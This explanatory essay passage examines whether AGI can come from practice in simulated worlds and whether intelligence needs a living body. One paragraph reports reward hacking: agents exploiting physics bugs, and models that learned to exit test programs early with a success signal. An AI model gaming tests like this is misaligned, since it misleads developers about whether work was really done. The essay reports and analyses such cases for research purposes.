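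DeepSeek also tested whether this training helps with unfamiliar tasks. It took a model that had not yet had reinforcement learning, trained it only in the AI-written environments, and tested it on three benchmarks with tools and settings not included in its training. The model improved substantially, while another version, whose reinforcement learning covered only programming and search, did not. This supports Amodei's view that practice in varied environments generalises, but it also suggests that practice in only one or two areas does not improve performance across the rest of office work.

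### From simulation to a real robot

A policy that works in simulation often fails on a real robot because friction, weight or lighting differs. Domain randomisation addresses this by randomly varying such settings during training and maximising the policy's average reward across them, instead of its reward under one best guess. The real world may then be similar enough to the simulated ones for the policy to cope with it. A policy with memory can also estimate the friction from the first few moments of each run.

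OpenAI measured the effect in 2018 with Dactyl, a robot hand that turned a block to show a requested face. Its control policy practised only in simulation, with randomisation, for the equivalent of about a hundred years. On the real hand, the policy managed a median of 13 turns in a row before the hand dropped the block or got stuck. A policy that had practised without randomisation managed a median of zero. In simulation, the randomised policy usually reached the limit of 50 turns. Much of its skill therefore carried over to the real hand, but far from all of it.

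Varying the surroundings helps too. In Horizon Robotics' *Scaling Sim-to-Real Reinforcement Learning*, robot policies trained in more generated scenes did better in new scenes. A policy trained in a single scene became good at that scene but worse at new ones.

The most ambitious recent claims come from World Labs' *Building Worlds That Train Robots* (2026). The company reconstructed real tasks as simulations, trained policies entirely inside them, and ran the policies on several kinds of robot. One robot routed a power cord round a refrigerator, another moved test tubes, and each worked for an hour without help. These are the company's own demonstrations, and it does not give success rates. World Labs also built each simulation from recordings of the actual robot, objects and task, so the policies relied on physical experience indirectly, through the simulator, despite the description "zero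 real-world training data".

Simulators seem to be better at ranking robot policies than at predicting how often they will succeed. World Labs tested each version of a policy 2,000 times in simulation and 100 times on a real robot, and versions that did better in one generally did better in the other. With only 50 real trials for each of two sets of starting positions, chance could shift a success rate by 14 percentage points either way, so small differences between versions mean little. NVIDIA's *SimFoundry* builds a simulation from a single video. Its simulated success rates had a correlation of 0.911 with real ones, but it predicted a 28 per cent success rate for one policy that achieved 16 per cent on the real robot. Runway's *accelerating robot policy evaluation*, which uses a learned simulator, likewise claims roughly correct rankings but not accurate success rates.

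### Skill without new facts

A simulator can't contain facts about the world that were missing from the data and code that went into it. Information theory makes this precise. Suppose an agent's only contact with the world *W* is through a simulator that developers built from data and code *D*. Then

I(*W*; agent) ≤ I(*W*; *D*)

where I is mutual information, the number of bits that one thing reveals about another. No amount of practice can raise the left side above the right.

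World Labs' Atlas, a model from September 2026, generates views of a place from any camera position. From one photograph of a garden, it produced an aerial view in which the garden was accurate but everything around it was invented. Adding a second photograph corrected the cottage next door, and a third corrected the main house. A robot that practised in the first version might get better at finding its way round gardens, but it would learn false facts about this garden's surroundings.

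No published result yet shows what agents can learn in Atlas's worlds, since World Labs' robot experiments predate Atlas. Diario TI's *World Labs presenta Atlas, un modelo de IA* (2026) notes that the company did its own evaluations and that the model's value for robotics will depend on how accurately it reproduces physical behaviour.

The inequality limits facts but not skill. The rules of Go fit on a page. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero started with those rules and random moves, played 4.9 million games against itself in three days, and then won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated Lee Sedol. The rules had always determined which moves were good, but nobody had worked out the consequences. AlphaGo Zero computed them through practice, much as a student gains skill from a textbook's exercises that she didn't get from reading the chapter.

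Whether a simulator is good enough therefore depends on what an agent is meant to learn from it. An agent could learn to stack plates in a simulation with roughly the right weights and friction, but not that the plates in a particular restaurant have chipped bases, unless somebody had measured them.

### Small errors and false victories

A learned simulator feeds its own output back in as input, so mistakes can build up. If each step has a 0.1 per cent chance of a mistake, the chance that a run of 1,000 steps contains none is

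0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

or about 37 per cent. For the 24,000 steps that a diamond takes, it is about one in 27 billion.

Like LeCun's similar argument about long answers, this overstates the danger, because most errors in a simulated world, such as a leaf in the wrong place, don't matter. But a missing iron ingot spoils the run, and Dreamer 4's simulator sometimes blurs or changes the items a player is carrying. Its context also covers only the last 9.6 seconds, so a player who looks away from a hut for longer may find a different one on turning back. A language model can check its answer by rereading it, but the simulator has no access to the real Minecraft to check its predictions against.

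Hafner and colleagues reduce the problem by starting each practice run from a real recorded frame and using an estimate of future reward in place of everything after the run ends, so the simulator never has to stay accurate for 20 minutes. They also add a little noise to the earlier frames so that the network learns to handle errors in the frames it generates.

Agents make a simulator's errors worse by learning to exploit them. In 2018 David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber trained an agent in a learned simulation of a scene from the game Doom, where it had to dodge fireballs for as long as possible. When the simulator had little randomness, the agent survived in it for 2,086 steps on average, almost the maximum, because it had found a way of moving that kept the simulated monsters from firing. In the real game it lasted 193 steps, slightly less than an agent that moved at random. When Ha and Schmidhuber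 made the simulator less predictable, the agent survived for only 918 steps in the simulator but 1,092 in the real game because, as with domain randomisation, it could no longer rely on a quirk of one simulator.

Coded worlds have the same problem. In OpenAI's 2019 hide-and-seek experiment, agents learned to climb onto a box and "surf" it over walls, because the physics engine let them move a box while standing on it. Anthropic reported in 2025 that models in programming environments had learned to end a test program early with a signal that meant success. Training reinforces whatever earns the reward, whether or not it solves the task. Developers can fix faults in an environment when they notice them, but a more capable agent will find subtler ones.

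### Weight, touch and other people

In most games, lifting a full bucket takes the same key press as lifting an empty one. SIMA 2 therefore wouldn't learn from carrying virtual buckets how to brace against a heavy load, as a child quickly does with real ones. Physics engines for robotics do compute forces and can report them to the agent, so this limitation depends partly on the choice of environment. Rigid objects are easier to simulate than cables and packaging, which World Labs admits bend in ways that simple models don't capture. It also admits that the friction and weight of real objects are often uncertain. Touch matters a great deal for work with the hands, which is why it's hard to strike a match with numb fingers, but it probably matters less for the cognitive tasks in most definitions of AGI.

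People are a bigger problem for virtual environments, because so many cognitive tasks involve them. Self-play succeeds in Go partly because a strong move works against any opponent, but in cooperation a good move depends on what the partner does. In 2019 Micah Carroll and colleagues trained agents to cook together in a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Agents that had practised only with copies of themselves did well with those copies but badly with human partners, whose habits they had never encountered. Agents that practised with an imitation of a human player did better with people.

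Language models can now supply much better imitations of people. Joon Sung Park and colleagues (2024) interviewed 1,052 people for two hours each and had a model answer survey questions as each person would. It predicted their answers 85 per cent as accurately as the people repeated their own answers two weeks later. That is impressive, but surveys measure opinions people already hold. A negotiator or a teacher needs to know how someone will react to a new offer or a new explanation, and what the relationship will be like in six months. If simulated people don't respond as real people would, an agent that practises on them will learn the wrong skills for dealing with real people.

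### Is low fidelity only a practical limit?

Ma and Narayanan, who deny that intelligence needs a body, call the poverty of digital environments "a practical constraint, not a theoretical one". They cite the sampling theorem, according to which a recording can capture a continuous signal exactly if its sampling rate is more than twice the signal's highest frequency. Compact disc audio uses 44,100 samples a second, which is enough for every pitch people can hear. They add that human senses have limited resolution.

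This answers the worry that digital signals are too coarse, but recording a world is easier than simulating one. A perfect film of a kitchen doesn't show what would have happened if the cook had dropped the pan. A simulator needs the right laws and starting facts to work that out. The laws that govern pans are well known, and the obstacle is the amount of computation they require, so Ma and Narayanan are right on this point. The starting facts have to come from measurement, so somebody or something must make contact with the physical world, though it could be a surveyor with a camera instead of the learner.

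I think the claim is true when applied to simulating people, but not much help. Nothing in principle prevents an accurate simulation of a colleague, but it would have to do whatever the colleague can do, including reason and learn, so a developer who could build one would already have something close to AGI. The practical alternative is to let an agent work with real people through a screen. This loses the speed and safety of simulation but doesn't require a physical body.

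### Which skills have come from virtual experience

AlphaGo Zero learned to judge positions in Go, and AdA learned to discover hidden rules by experiment. These are the clearest cases of cognitive skills learned in virtual environments, because neither agent had human examples and so could not have got the skill from people with bodies. An earlier version of Dreamer also learned to carry out a long series of dependent steps in a game.

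In other cases, virtual practice built on human data. SIMA 2 learned to navigate and use tools in unfamiliar games, and language-model agents learned to use unfamiliar software, but both started from a model trained on human text. Dreamer 4 started from human play. These results show that virtual practice can add skills that a model did not get from text alone, but not that practice would have been enough without the text.

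Virtual environments have produced no comparable result for judgement, or for common sense about physical events outside the simulator. In every success so far, a rule, a checking program or another model could score an attempt soon after it ended. A virtual editor could cut a million interviews in an afternoon, but it would learn which cuts were dull only if its simulated audience got bored at the same moments as a real one.

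## Does general intelligence require a living body?

Some biologists and philosophers think that only something that must keep rebuilding itself or die, as an organism must, can be generally intelligent. On this view, simulated bodies and robots both fall short, and a robot with excellent cameras and hands is no closer to general intelligence than a chatbot.

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) describes a robot's body, apart from its sensors, as hard, inert material that is insensitive to changes in temperature, flow or chemical concentration. Cold changes how the cells in a person's hand work, whereas a steel hand detects cold only where an engineer has fitted a temperature sensor.

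### Cells that make themselves

In the early 1970s the Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela coined the word "autopoiesis", or self-making, for what distinguishes living things from machines. An autopoietic system continually produces the parts it consists of, and those parts carry out the production. Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, uses the cell as an example:

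1. The cell's metabolism turns nutrients into proteins, fats and other large molecules.
2. Conditions inside the cell let these molecules fold and assemble into working parts, including the membrane around it.
3. The membrane lets nutrients in and waste out, which maintains those conditions.

If any of these processes stops, the others soon stop too. A car factory, by contrast, makes cars, and somebody else has to build and repair the factory.

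Enactivism, an approach that Varela helped to found, uses this idea to explain how anything can matter to anyone. Sugar has no value in itself, but it is good for a bacterium because the bacterium will fall apart without energy. No programmer had to decide that. For things to matter to it, an organism must respond to its surroundings as well as make itself. Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman (2022), in *How Organisms Come to Know the World*, say that things begin to matter once an organism can regulate its own boundary and select actions according to what is good or bad for it. If they are right, enactivism explains why, as Haugeland complained, computers don't care about anything.

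Getting from there to general intelligence is harder. Oak trees make themselves but don't have general intelligence, so being alive is not sufficient for it. Much of what people care about also has little to do with staying alive. A mathematician, for example, may forget lunch while working on a conjecture. Even if caring began with survival, enactivists still have to show that a machine that doesn't care in this way will fail at some task.

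Jaeger argues that organisms set their own goals, whereas an algorithm's goals always come from someone else. But a bacterium didn't choose to look for sugar. Natural selection produced bacteria that do. The difference is that the bacterium's goal benefits the bacterium, while a program's goal usually benefits the program's owner. We can't infer from this how well either one can pursue its goal.

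### The engine block and the coconut

Roli and colleagues make the most detailed attempt to connect life with capability. They argue in four steps:

1. A general intelligence has to be able to find new uses for things.
2. Nobody can list all the uses of a thing in advance, or deduce one use from another.
3. An algorithm works only with the objects, properties and operations that its designers gave it, at least implicitly.
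4. An algorithm therefore can't find really new uses, so no algorithm can be an AGI.

They call such uses affordances. Someone with a leaking ceiling might plug the hole with a cork wrapped in a waxed rag and tape it in place. An engine block is meant to drive a car, but it can also serve as a paperweight, hold wine bottles in its cylinders or crack coconuts on its corners. You can't infer from its use as a paperweight that it can also crack coconuts.

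They think a robot has the same problem. Suppose the robot has to open coconuts and its only tool is an engine block. By moving about at random, it might discover that the block has hard, sharp corners. But it wouldn't know that the corners are useful and that being able to push the block to the left is not. If opening a coconut took several such discoveries, the robot would have no way to tell that it was getting closer.

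The first step is plausible, and the second is true in the sense that nobody could list everything one can do with a screwdriver. Kauffman and Roli (2021), in *The World Is Not a Theorem*, go further and argue that set theory doesn't apply to affordances, and therefore that no theory based on it could deduce how life will evolve.

But a program can produce something without having a list that contains it. Take all the texts of 1,000 characters that one can write with 100 different characters. There are

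100¹⁰⁰⁰ = 10²⁰⁰⁰

of them, and they include every use of an engine block that anyone will ever describe in that space. A language model can in principle produce any of them. Restricting it to a given set of characters therefore doesn't exclude any idea that a person could put into words. The difficulty is to pick out the good ideas, which is the frame problem again, and systems can be better or worse at that.

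Roli and colleagues compare a program's world to Lego. The bricks fit together in endless ways, but someone with a knife and sticky tape can do things the bricks' designers never allowed for. But knives, tape and people are combinations of atoms, which also have fixed properties. If new combinations of given parts don't count as new, it is hard to see how organisms could produce anything new either.

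### Programs that find new ideas

Computer programs can also add to the concepts they start with. DreamCoder, which Kevin Ellis and colleagues developed around 2020, learns to write short programs. When the same piece of code turns up in several solutions, DreamCoder adds it to its library as a new operation and uses it to solve harder problems. Starting from simple operations on lists, it built an operation that finds the largest number and used that to build one that sorts a list, neither of which its developers had defined.

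Roli and colleagues would say that sorting was already implicit in the operations DreamCoder started with. It was, but every theorem is implicit in its axioms in the same way. If that disqualifies a discovery, it also disqualifies Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's last theorem, whose insights they say no algorithm could have. Yet a program that went through all possible formal proofs in order of length would eventually reach a version of his proof, assuming it can be written out in full formal detail, as most mathematicians believe. Wiles's achievement is impressive because he found the proof within a few years.

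Machines have also discovered new mathematics. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in 2025, uses language models to suggest changes to a program, scores the results with other software, and builds on the best ones. It found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 grids of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The previous best method of that kind, from 1969, needed 49.

The developers gave AlphaEvolve its task and scoring rule, and Roli and colleagues object that machines always get their measure of success from outside. But this is a different objection, because a machine can discover things without having chosen what to look for. It also doesn't explain why the robot would fail with the coconuts, because in that example the robot already has its goal.

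The robot model RT-2 came close to passing the coconut test when it chose a rock as an improvised hammer. It had the advantage of learning from text and pictures made by people who knew about rocks, whereas the robot in the example starts with no relevant knowledge. People would also find the coconut much harder if they had never heard of cracking things open.

A physical robot can benefit from properties that nobody described to it. *Emergence of Organisms*, an earlier paper by Kauffman and Roli, describes a hypothetical floor-sweeping robot whose aluminium body gets dented. The dent fits over bumps in the floor, and since the bumps are near the charging sockets, the robot can recharge faster. A robot that learns from results could start to use the dent without having a concept of a dent.

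Roli and colleagues also claim that a program's outputs depend entirely on its inputs, so nothing it does comes from its own history. *Thoughts on paper How Organisms Come to Know the World*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, includes the reply that a language model's weights are the result of its history, and that its context holds more recent history. The model didn't make its own hardware, but that is a separate matter from whether its behavior comes from its history.

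Near the end of their paper, Roli and colleagues compare their conclusion that every formal model of an organism will miss some of its behaviour to Gödel's theorem that any consistent formal theory of arithmetic leaves some true statements unproved. They concede that one can always extend the model to cover what it missed, though the process never ends, and that the statements about numbers that arithmetic misses rarely matter in practice. *Naturalizing relevance realization*, which develops the argument further, also claims only that no algorithm can completely capture how organisms pick out what is relevant. AGI doesn't require completeness, because it has to match people, who don't find every use for an engine block either.

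### The argument from complex systems

Landgrebe and Smith (2022), in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, argue that AGI is mathematically impossible. Jobst Landgrebe runs an AI software company, and Barry Smith is a philosopher. Their argument also has a chain of premises:

1. Human intelligence is an ability of the brain and nervous system, which form a complex dynamic system.
2. Nobody can model such a system in mathematics well enough to run it on a computer.
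3. A machine could equal human intelligence only by means of such a model.

Complex systems in their sense include the weather and the stock market. Simon (2023), a philosopher who reviewed the book, lists seven features they have, such as parts that change their function, a steady supply of energy that keeps them from settling down, and chaos. In a chaotic system, small differences at the start become large ones. A standard example is the rule

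*x* → 4*x*(1 − *x*)

Suppose we apply the rule repeatedly to two starting values that differ by one ten-billionth. The difference roughly doubles at each step, so after about 33 steps the two series no longer resemble each other. If one series is a computer model's forecast of the other, the forecast has failed by then.

The model is still a very good example of the same kind of system. In both series, *x* is above 0.5 about half the time, and no statistical test would distinguish the model from the original. Simon makes this distinction about hurricanes. A model may show how hurricanes behave in general without predicting where a particular one will come ashore. Uploading a particular person would perhaps require accuracy about that individual, but an AGI only has to think as well as people do, without predicting what any particular person will think.

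Landgrebe and Smith have a second argument for the third premise. They argue that people cope with a world full of complex systems, so a machine would have to do so too, and that it would need adequate models of those systems. Simon replies that people don't have such models. Our best help with hurricanes, for example, comes from imperfect computer forecasts. A machine can use rough models too, and if those aren't enough for coping, then people can't cope either.

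The second premise is also doubtful in the strong form their argument needs. Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, argues that they show at most that perfect models are impossible in practice with today's mathematics, and that a machine may not need perfection. Simon adds that a neural network in training already has several of the seven features.

The history of language models is probably the best reason to reject the third premise. Developers trained networks on text without modeling the brain in any detail, and the networks became good at conversation, programming and mathematics. The book also argues that machines will not master human language. That claim looks much less plausible than it did in 2022, although the book's core argument is unchanged in the second edition.

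Even if Landgrebe and Smith's argument worked, it wouldn't show that AGI needs life, because non-living systems such as the weather are also complex. A machine made of a suitably complex non-living material would satisfy their premises as well as a cell would.

### Machines with something to lose

Other researchers who start from biology want to build machines that have needs. In 2019 Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio suggested making robots from soft, easily damaged materials full of sensors. Such a robot would have to keep its internal state within safe limits, as the body does with its temperature, a process biologists call homeostasis. Man and Damasio expected the robot to adapt better because what it perceived would have consequences for it.

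*Need is All You Need* (Man, Damasio and Neven, 2022) tested a simple version in software. A network had to recognise handwritten digits, with its own learning rate at stake, the number that sets how much its weights change after each example. Digits from 0 to 4 could lower the rate and digits from 5 to 9 could raise it. At regular intervals, for instance every 100 images, the network could "ingest" a digit or reject it. It chose by simulating both options on recent images and comparing the accuracy.

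The researchers made the environment unstable by repeatedly swapping labels, so that pictures of zeros might suddenly count as nines. With no swaps, the network with needs did slightly worse than one with a constant learning rate. With a swap every 100 images, the constant-rate network fell almost to chance, while the network with needs kept improving. The network with needs also did well when stable and unstable periods alternated, though its learning rate tended to stay high after an unstable period ended.

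It isn't clear that having something at stake produced this gain. In the published pseudocode, the change in learning rate depends on the network's answer, whether or not that answer is correct, so misreading a digit can't harm the network. A mistake only affects whether the network tries a higher or lower rate, and the network keeps the new rate only if its accuracy on recent images improves. A program that chose between higher and lower at random might do equally well without having anything at stake. Man and colleagues compared their network with one whose rate changed at random, but not with one that kept random changes only when they improved accuracy. They acknowledge that they used only two simple sets of images and didn't compare their network with standard methods that adjust the learning rate.

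Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues (2025), in *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care*, propose a more ambitious version. Damasio is again a co-author. In most reinforcement learning, an agent that "dies" starts again. Theirs would be mortal, in that some states would end its existence and nobody would reset it. To stay out of such states, it should maximise what researchers call empowerment, its influence over what happens next:

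empowerment = max I(*A*; *S*′)

Here I(*A*; *S*′) is the number of bits of information that the agent's action *A* gives about the resulting state *S*′, and the maximum is over all the ways of choosing actions. If a robot stands in a hall and can reliably reach any of four rooms, its empowerment over that move is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. If somebody locks two of the doors, its empowerment falls to 1 bit. A wrecked robot has zero empowerment because its choice of action doesn't affect the resulting state.

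Christov-Moore and colleagues argue that an agent that protects its options over a long life will have to learn how its world works, and that this knowledge will carry over to new situations. They also expect it to look after others on whom its future depends. They outline a framework for testing this proposal but don't report a result. They allow that vulnerability comes in degrees and that a simulated agent can have some, for example if it has to find a resource to keep its eyesight. The proposal therefore requires an agent that can be harmed, but not necessarily one made of cells.

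*Nociception as a Control Primitive* (2026) reports clearer gains. Its agents each get only one body, and they sense damage to it, remember it, and count it as a cost. As a result, two out of three bodies had a longer working life and none had a shorter one. One body lasted 4.4 years longer, and almost all of the benefit came from remembering the damage. Output rose for 77 per cent and fell for 23 per cent. The agents became better at limiting wear on their bodies, which is useful for a robot. But the study covers only one trade and one joint, and it gives no evidence that they became better at reasoning.

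Some enactivists think that language, too, depends on precariousness, which means that the agent's own continuation is at risk. *Incorporating Machine-Others* (2026) argues that language models lack true linguistic agency, so the person talking to one has to do more to keep the conversation going. Others think a machine could have this agency. *Synthetic Linguistic Agency* (2026) takes three conditions from the enactivist literature: a continuing body, participation in a shared activity, and precariousness. It holds that a simulated body can count if its state changes with what happens to it and affects what it does later. Enactivists therefore disagree about whether software could qualify, and Jaeger would certainly say that it could not.

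Another way to look for an advantage is to study living tissue. *Neural Autopoiesis* (2020) compares cultured neurons with artificial neural networks. When an action could stop a stimulus, both learned the action. When nothing could stop it, the connections from the affected neurons weakened. The artificial networks did this too, so neither response required living tissue. In 2022 Brett Kagan and colleagues reported that about 800,000 human or mouse neurons in a dish improved at the video game Pong within five minutes, though they never played it well.

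### Programs that die with their hardware

A software agent with a backup copy isn't mortal in any serious sense. In 2022, Geoffrey Hinton described a kind of machine that would be mortal, and called the idea mortal computation. Normally a program runs equally well on any computer of the right type, because manufacturers go to great trouble to make chips behave identically. Hinton suggested saving energy by letting each chip have its own quirks and using training to adapt the program to them.

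Suppose a connection on one chip passes on 80 per cent of the strength the program sets, while the same connection on another chip passes on 120 per cent. If the task needs a strength of 4, the first chip will learn a setting of 5. That setting would produce a strength of 6 on the second chip instead of 4. The first chip's settings are therefore of little use to any other chip, and what it has learned is lost when it breaks unless it has taught another chip by example.

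*Mortal Computation* (2023) develops this into a formal framework to guide work on AGI and on machines that imitate living things. It draws on thermodynamics, enactivism and the philosophy of life and death. So far the main argument for mortal computers is that they would use less energy. Hinton used ordinary computers to test a learning method that might suit mortal ones, and it did slightly worse than the usual method on several small problems. He has since stressed that immortal programs have an advantage because thousands of identical copies can learn different things and share them all. If he is right, a machine whose program dies with its hardware will use less energy but learn less.

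### Replacing a brain one neuron at a time

Functionalists reject the claim that general intelligence requires a living body, because they define a mental capacity by what it does, whatever material carries it out. In the same way, a clock can run on springs, quartz or falling water. In the 1960s the philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that different physical systems can have the same mental state, since an octopus can presumably feel pain with a nervous system very different from ours. Philosophers call this multiple realisability. Ma and Narayanan rely on a similar idea when they say that a digital goal could be as demanding as survival.

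Multiple realisability doesn't mean that any material will do, since a useful knife can't be made out of butter, for example. Whether silicon is suitable for planning or judgement is therefore partly an empirical question, and silicon has turned out to be suitable for many abilities that people once thought were beyond it.

A well-known thought experiment is meant to settle the matter for the whole brain. Surgeons replace one of your neurons with a chip that receives the same signals and sends out the same signals at the same moments as the neuron would have. The neighbouring neurons are unaffected, so you go on talking and thinking as before. The surgeons replace the rest one by one until all 86 billion are chips. Your muscles have received the same signals throughout, so you can still do everything you could before, from telling jokes to filling in a tax return.

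A critic can deny that such chips are possible, because neurons do more than pass on signals. They also respond to hormones, grow new connections and get rid of waste, and some of this affects when they fire. The neuroscientist Anil Seth has argued that a perfect substitute might have to do all of it too, and might end up being alive. But a substitute doesn't have to be perfect to preserve capability. Coffee, fever and a bad night's sleep change how neurons fire all over the brain, and people can usually still reason.

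The person with the chips still has a living body, with a heart and stomach that send signals to the brain. To remove the body, the surgeons would have to replace those signals as well. If they succeeded, she would show that a mind can exercise its abilities without a living body, although she acquired them with one. But a manufacturer could then build the same chips with the same settings from scratch, and the result would have her abilities without ever having lived. The right settings would still be hard to find, because nobody knows how to read them from a brain, and training is the only method that has worked so far.

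John Searle, who devised the Chinese room, replied to arguments of this kind that we have no more reason to expect a simulated mind to think than to expect a simulated storm to make someone wet. He was right about storms, and his point also holds for the computer model of autopoiesis that Varela, Maturana and Ricardo Uribe published in 1974. In the model, simulated molecules form a membrane and repair it, but by their definition the simulated cell doesn't make itself, because it produces no real molecules.

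A simulated calculation is still a calculation. If a program simulates a pocket calculator adding 17 and 25, the answer is 42, and you can use it to pay a bill. A simulated chess player can beat you, and a relative in Hungary can understand a letter written by a simulated translator. A good enough simulation can do the same job as the original when the job is to get from the right inputs to the right outputs, but not when it is to produce something physical, such as rain or proteins. The tasks in most definitions of AGI, such as proving a theorem or planning a project, are of the first kind, though feeling hungry may not be.

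### Intelligence and consciousness

People who cite Seth against AGI often overlook that he separates consciousness from intelligence. His "biological naturalism" is a view about consciousness, which he thinks probably depends on properties of living things. The brain constantly predicts and regulates the state of the body, and on his account feelings such as hunger and fear are what this regulation is like from the inside. He connects this regulation to the way cells maintain themselves, so his view has much in common with enactivism. But he warns against assuming that machines will become conscious as they become more intelligent. On his view, a machine could in principle match people at every cognitive task without feeling anything.

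His view counts against AGI only if certain cognitive tasks are impossible without consciousness. Blindsight offers some support for this claim. People with damage to the brain's visual cortex may say that they see nothing in part of their field of view, yet guess far better than chance where a light is. But they generally don't use such information on their own initiative, for example to reach for a glass of water they want. Conscious sight therefore seems to help people act on what their eyes take in. But this evidence comes from human brains, and the claim has to hold for every possible system. A robot with a camera can reach for a glass unprompted, and hardly anyone thinks it is conscious.

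Not everyone who ties feelings to life claims that general intelligence requires a living body too. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* says that feelings require a self-producing body that the situation can affect. On this account, a language model can write that something makes it anxious without feeling anxiety. Yet the paper considers metacognition, the ability to examine one's own reasoning, fairly easy to build into a machine, and notes that programmers had done so by the 1980s. Metacognition is also the part of consciousness that Burnell and colleagues' framework tests for.

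### An assessment from July 2026

Bakshi reviewed embodiment in July 2026, among other possible requirements for general intelligence. He thinks there is good evidence that bodily experience shapes human concepts. But he concludes that it "goes beyond the available evidence" to claim that a system without a body cannot achieve general intelligence. He prefers the more moderate view that a body provides some structures of thought that training on language alone cannot.

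Bakshi works at a law firm, and his paper is a preprint that weighs other people's research, so his verdict carries no special authority, but it seems right to me. It applies more strongly to the claim that AGI needs a living body than to the claim that it needs a body of any kind. Someone who thinks the body must be alive has to explain away what robots can do as well as what chatbots can do, and has less evidence to draw on, because the kittens, children and patients in the studies were all alive, which leaves no non-living subjects for comparison.

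Bakshi leaves open a possibility that enactivists could develop. Human minds evolved under scarcity, in which food limited the size of the brain and the risk of injury shaped how people plan. He is unsure whether an AI system that has never faced such limits lacks something or is just a different kind of intelligence. Developers could investigate this without growing cells, by giving one of two otherwise identical agents a fixed lifetime allowance of computing time and deleting it when the allowance runs out.
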